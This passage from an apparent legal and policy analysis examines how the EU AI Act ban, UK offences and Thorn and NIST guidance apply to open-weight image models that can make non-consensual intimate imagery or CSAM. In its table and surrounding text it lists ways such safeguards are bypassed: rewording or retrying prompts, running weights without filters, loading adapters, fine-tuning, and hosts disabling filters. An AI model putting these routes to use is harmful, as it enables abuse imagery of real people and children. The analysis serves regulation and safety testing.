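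Developers can avoid some of this risk by testing indirectly. They can check whether a model can generate adult nudity and, separately, whether it can generate children in ordinary scenes. A model that can do both may be able to combine them. They can also test whether a prompt filter blocks a request without running the image model. Or they can use a harmless stand-in, as Creţu and colleagues did when they tested data filtering with pictures of children wearing glasses.

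These methods can overstate or understate a model's danger. A model may draw both subjects well but have safety training that reliably stops it from combining them, so an indirect test would overstate the danger. Another may pass every test of its prompt filter but produce the prohibited content when someone runs the weights without the filter. A direct test is the best way to find out whether safety training works on the content it is meant to prevent, which is the main argument for a scheme like the UK's.

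The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, makes it a crime to publish nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), including AI-generated images, and requires platforms to remove it within 48 hours of a valid request. The law applies after images have been made and does not require developers to test a model or stage its release.

### The EU prohibition

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has prohibited certain AI systems that produce NCII or CSAM. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added them to Article 5 of the AI Act, the list of practices that the EU bans outright. It is illegal to place such a system on the EU market or put it into service in either of two cases:

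- Producing the material is the system's intended purpose.
- Producing it is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

It is also illegal to use any AI system for the purpose of making this material. A company that makes lawful pictures with a badly protected model does not break this rule, and neither does someone who produces a prohibited picture by accident.

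For NCII, the ban covers realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. It excludes cartoons and partly nude pictures that leave the intimate parts covered. Some of the Grok pictures, which put real people in revealing clothes, may therefore fall outside it.

Under the AI Act, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €40 million would risk a fine of up to €2.8 million if it counted as small or medium-sized, and up to €35 million if it did not.

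### When are weights an AI system?

The new ban refers to AI systems, and weights alone are not a system under the AI Act. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's rules, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. The Act regulates general-purpose AI models separately, and the new ban does not mention such models.

Developers often publish more than the weights. The Kontext [dev] repository included filters, and programs such as ComfyUI could run the model from the first day. It is uncertain how much accompanying software is needed before a release of weights counts as a release of a system. A developer that provides a working demonstration has clearly provided a system, while one that uploads only the weights has a good argument that it has not.

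The European Union probably meant the ban to cover at least some open releases. A recital to the new regulation mentions "open-source releases" as a factor in deciding what corrections a provider can reasonably make, which would be pointless if the ban never applied to them. The AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its rules, but not those that fall under Article 5, so a free licence does not take a system outside the ban.

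The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the prohibition and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, so its official reading may change. Only the EU's courts can settle what the law means.

### A developer that publishes weights

Suppose a developer publishes a general image editor with the software to run it. The editor isn't intended for producing NCII, so the developer has to consider whether someone could foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce NCII without significant technical modification. The regulation's operative text and recitals do not define "significant technical modification". The table gives one plausible reading.

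| How someone gets the prohibited picture | Significant technical modification? |
|---|---|
| Rewords the prompt or tries again | No, the system is unchanged |
| Runs the model without its separate filter | Probably not, since this takes little skill |
| Loads an adapter that someone else trained | Unclear, since it is easy for the user but took someone else some work |
| Trains the model on explicit pictures | Probably, since this takes data and computing power and changes the model's behaviour |

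If leaving out a filter isn't a significant modification, the developer can't rely on the filter supplied with the download. The safeguards in the weights would have to be adequate by themselves, and the relevant evidence would be how the model performs with filters switched off. Under the significant-modification test, the developer would probably not be responsible for everything people can do by fine-tuning its model. But this boundary may move as training becomes easier, because a change that counts as significant today may later take little effort.

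The word "reproducible" is also open to interpretation, since the regulation gives no failure rate. A prompt that works nine times out of ten clearly qualifies. But suppose that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. FLUX 3 Image Klein makes a picture in about four seconds on a high-end gaming card, so someone would wait less than seven minutes on average for a success. A violative rate that looks low in a test could therefore still make the outcome reproducible for someone at home who keeps trying.

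The recitals' examples of safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting use and detecting abuse. Only the first two affect the weights. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The ban itself is worded more strictly and requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material.

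Black Forest Labs' comparison with rival models is some evidence that its safeguards match or exceed the state of the art. The company would need absolute failure rates to show that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the likelihood of a prohibited picture, and it may be able to give those rates to a regulator in private.

The regulation doesn't explicitly require a provider to test before release, but without testing, a provider would find it hard to show that a safeguard works. The European Union recognises red-teaming as a legitimate reason to use a system that can make CSAM, where national law provides a defence. A tester still has to find that defence in the criminal law of each country involved, so the regulation does not create an EU-wide version of the UK's planned scheme.

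The regulation does not require staged release either, but staging would help a developer comply, because the developer can correct reported misuse for every user only while the model stays on its servers. Under the recitals, the corrections a provider can reasonably make depend on how it distributed the system. Open developers therefore do not have to make corrections that are impossible for them, but the safeguards they put in place before release matter more.

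AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the effects of automated systems, has raised concerns about the liability of open-source providers. Uncertainty about liability could be hardest on small projects that can't afford legal advice. But exempting every open release would let a company avoid the ban by publishing an undressing app's code and weights instead of running the app itself. Clear guidance on fine-tuning and third-party adapters would help small projects without creating that loophole.

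The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A test by contracted specialists therefore fits the exemption much better than a beta in which design companies use the model for their customers' work.

The AI Act also requires providers of image generators to put machine-readable marks on their outputs so that they can be detected as AI-generated. The European Union gave providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to comply. People who run a model at home may still be able to leave the marks out.

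### Hosts and publishers of altered versions

A hosting partner can less easily argue that it offers only weights, because its customers send a request and get a picture back. If it offers the service under its own name, it is probably a provider with its own duties. It also controls the running system, so regulators can reasonably expect it to do more. The recitals suggest that providers with this control could monitor for misuse and offer ways to report it.

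Several hosts let their API customers turn the filter off, which could therefore become a legal problem in the EU. Changing a setting is not a significant technical modification by any ordinary reading. A host could still argue that it checks for abuse in other ways, or that the model's own safety training is adequate. But an optional filter is hard to defend if it is the main safeguard.

Someone who publishes an altered model specifically to make NCII meets the intended-purpose test and cannot rely on safeguards against that use as a defence. But a LoRA adapter published on its own may count as a component rather than a system. The AI Act also defines making a system available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not it is free. A hobbyist who uploads an adapter anonymously may therefore fall outside the definition, while a business that offers it through an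 app would not.

The ban is also limited because the AI Act's definition of a deployer, the person or organisation using a system, excludes personal, non-professional use. If a teenager made fake pictures of a classmate at home, criminal law would probably apply rather than this ban.

Fine-tuning a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safeguards by accident. The intended-purpose test would not apply to a business that published such a version, but the test of foreseeable and reproducible output might. The business would therefore have good reason to repeat the safety tests on the fine-tuned version.

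### UK offences for making and supplying tools

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates two criminal offences that cover files as well as complete systems. Section 99 deals with tools for making fake intimate images, and section 72 deals with CSAM generators in England and Wales. Both define a "thing" to include "information in electronic form", which seems broad enough to cover bare weights or a LoRA.

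| | EU prohibition | UK intimate-image tools | UK CSAM generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts covered | Placing on the market, putting into service, using | Making, adapting, supplying, offering | The same, and possessing |
| Bare weights | Uncertain | Apparently covered | Apparently covered |
| Role of safeguards | Part of the test for general systems | Defence of taking all reasonable steps | No such defence |
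| Maximum penalty | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Three years in prison, a fine, or both | Five years in prison, a fine, or both |
| In force | 2 December 2026 | 29 June 2026 | Not by late July 2026 |

Neither UK offence covers every model that could produce the material. The intimate-image offence covers a tool if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think it was made or supplied for creating such images. An adapter advertised for undressing people qualifies, even if it can also make harmless pictures, while a general image editor with serious safeguards probably doesn't. A general model is a harder case if its developer publishes it knowing that it readily produces NCII.

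The developer would then need to prove that it took all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual use. Section 99 does not list those steps or mention testing or staged release. But a developer that tested the model and fixed the faults before publishing would have a much better defence than one that did neither. The offence therefore gives companies a reason to test, even though section 111 leaves testing voluntary. Directors and managers can be personally liable if a company commits the offence with their consent or connivance.

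Once in force, the CSAM offence will apply to people who keep a tool made for creating CSAM, even if they do nothing else with it. This will give police grounds to act against people who still have copies of such an adapter after a website has removed it. People will have a defence if they received the tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was.

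A repository that stores a user's upload commits neither offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it, or blocks access, once it finds out. Neither section requires repositories to test uploads or look for prohibited models, which Kamachee and colleagues would like them to do. The exemption doesn't seem to fit a host that chooses a model and runs it for customers, because no user stored the model there.

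Both offences can apply to acts abroad by UK nationals and companies, which could include Stability AI, based in London. It is less clear whether they apply to a foreign developer whose weights someone in England downloads.

### Voluntary guidance from Thorn and NIST

Developers also cite voluntary guidance, which can be more specific than the law about what to do before release. Thorn, a US child-protection charity, developed *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) with the organisation All Tech Is Human. The guidance recommends that companies test models for child-safety risks throughout development, within the limits of the law, use the findings in further training, and release models only after evaluating them.

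Thorn's guidance also gives phased deployment and red-teaming as examples of how a company can assess a model before hosting it. A developer could therefore follow the guidance by red-teaming a model, without a private beta or a period of hosted access. Stability AI and Civitai were among the companies that committed to the principles in April 2024. The commitments concern children, so they did not oblige Civitai to remove models of real adults, which it banned only in May 2025.

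*Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers both child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery. It describes filtering training data, prompts and outputs, matching images against known abuse material, and red-teaming. It doesn't require any of these methods or prescribe a sequence from private testing to hosted access to published weights. A developer can therefore cite it to support testing, but not to show that the stages of a release were in the right order.
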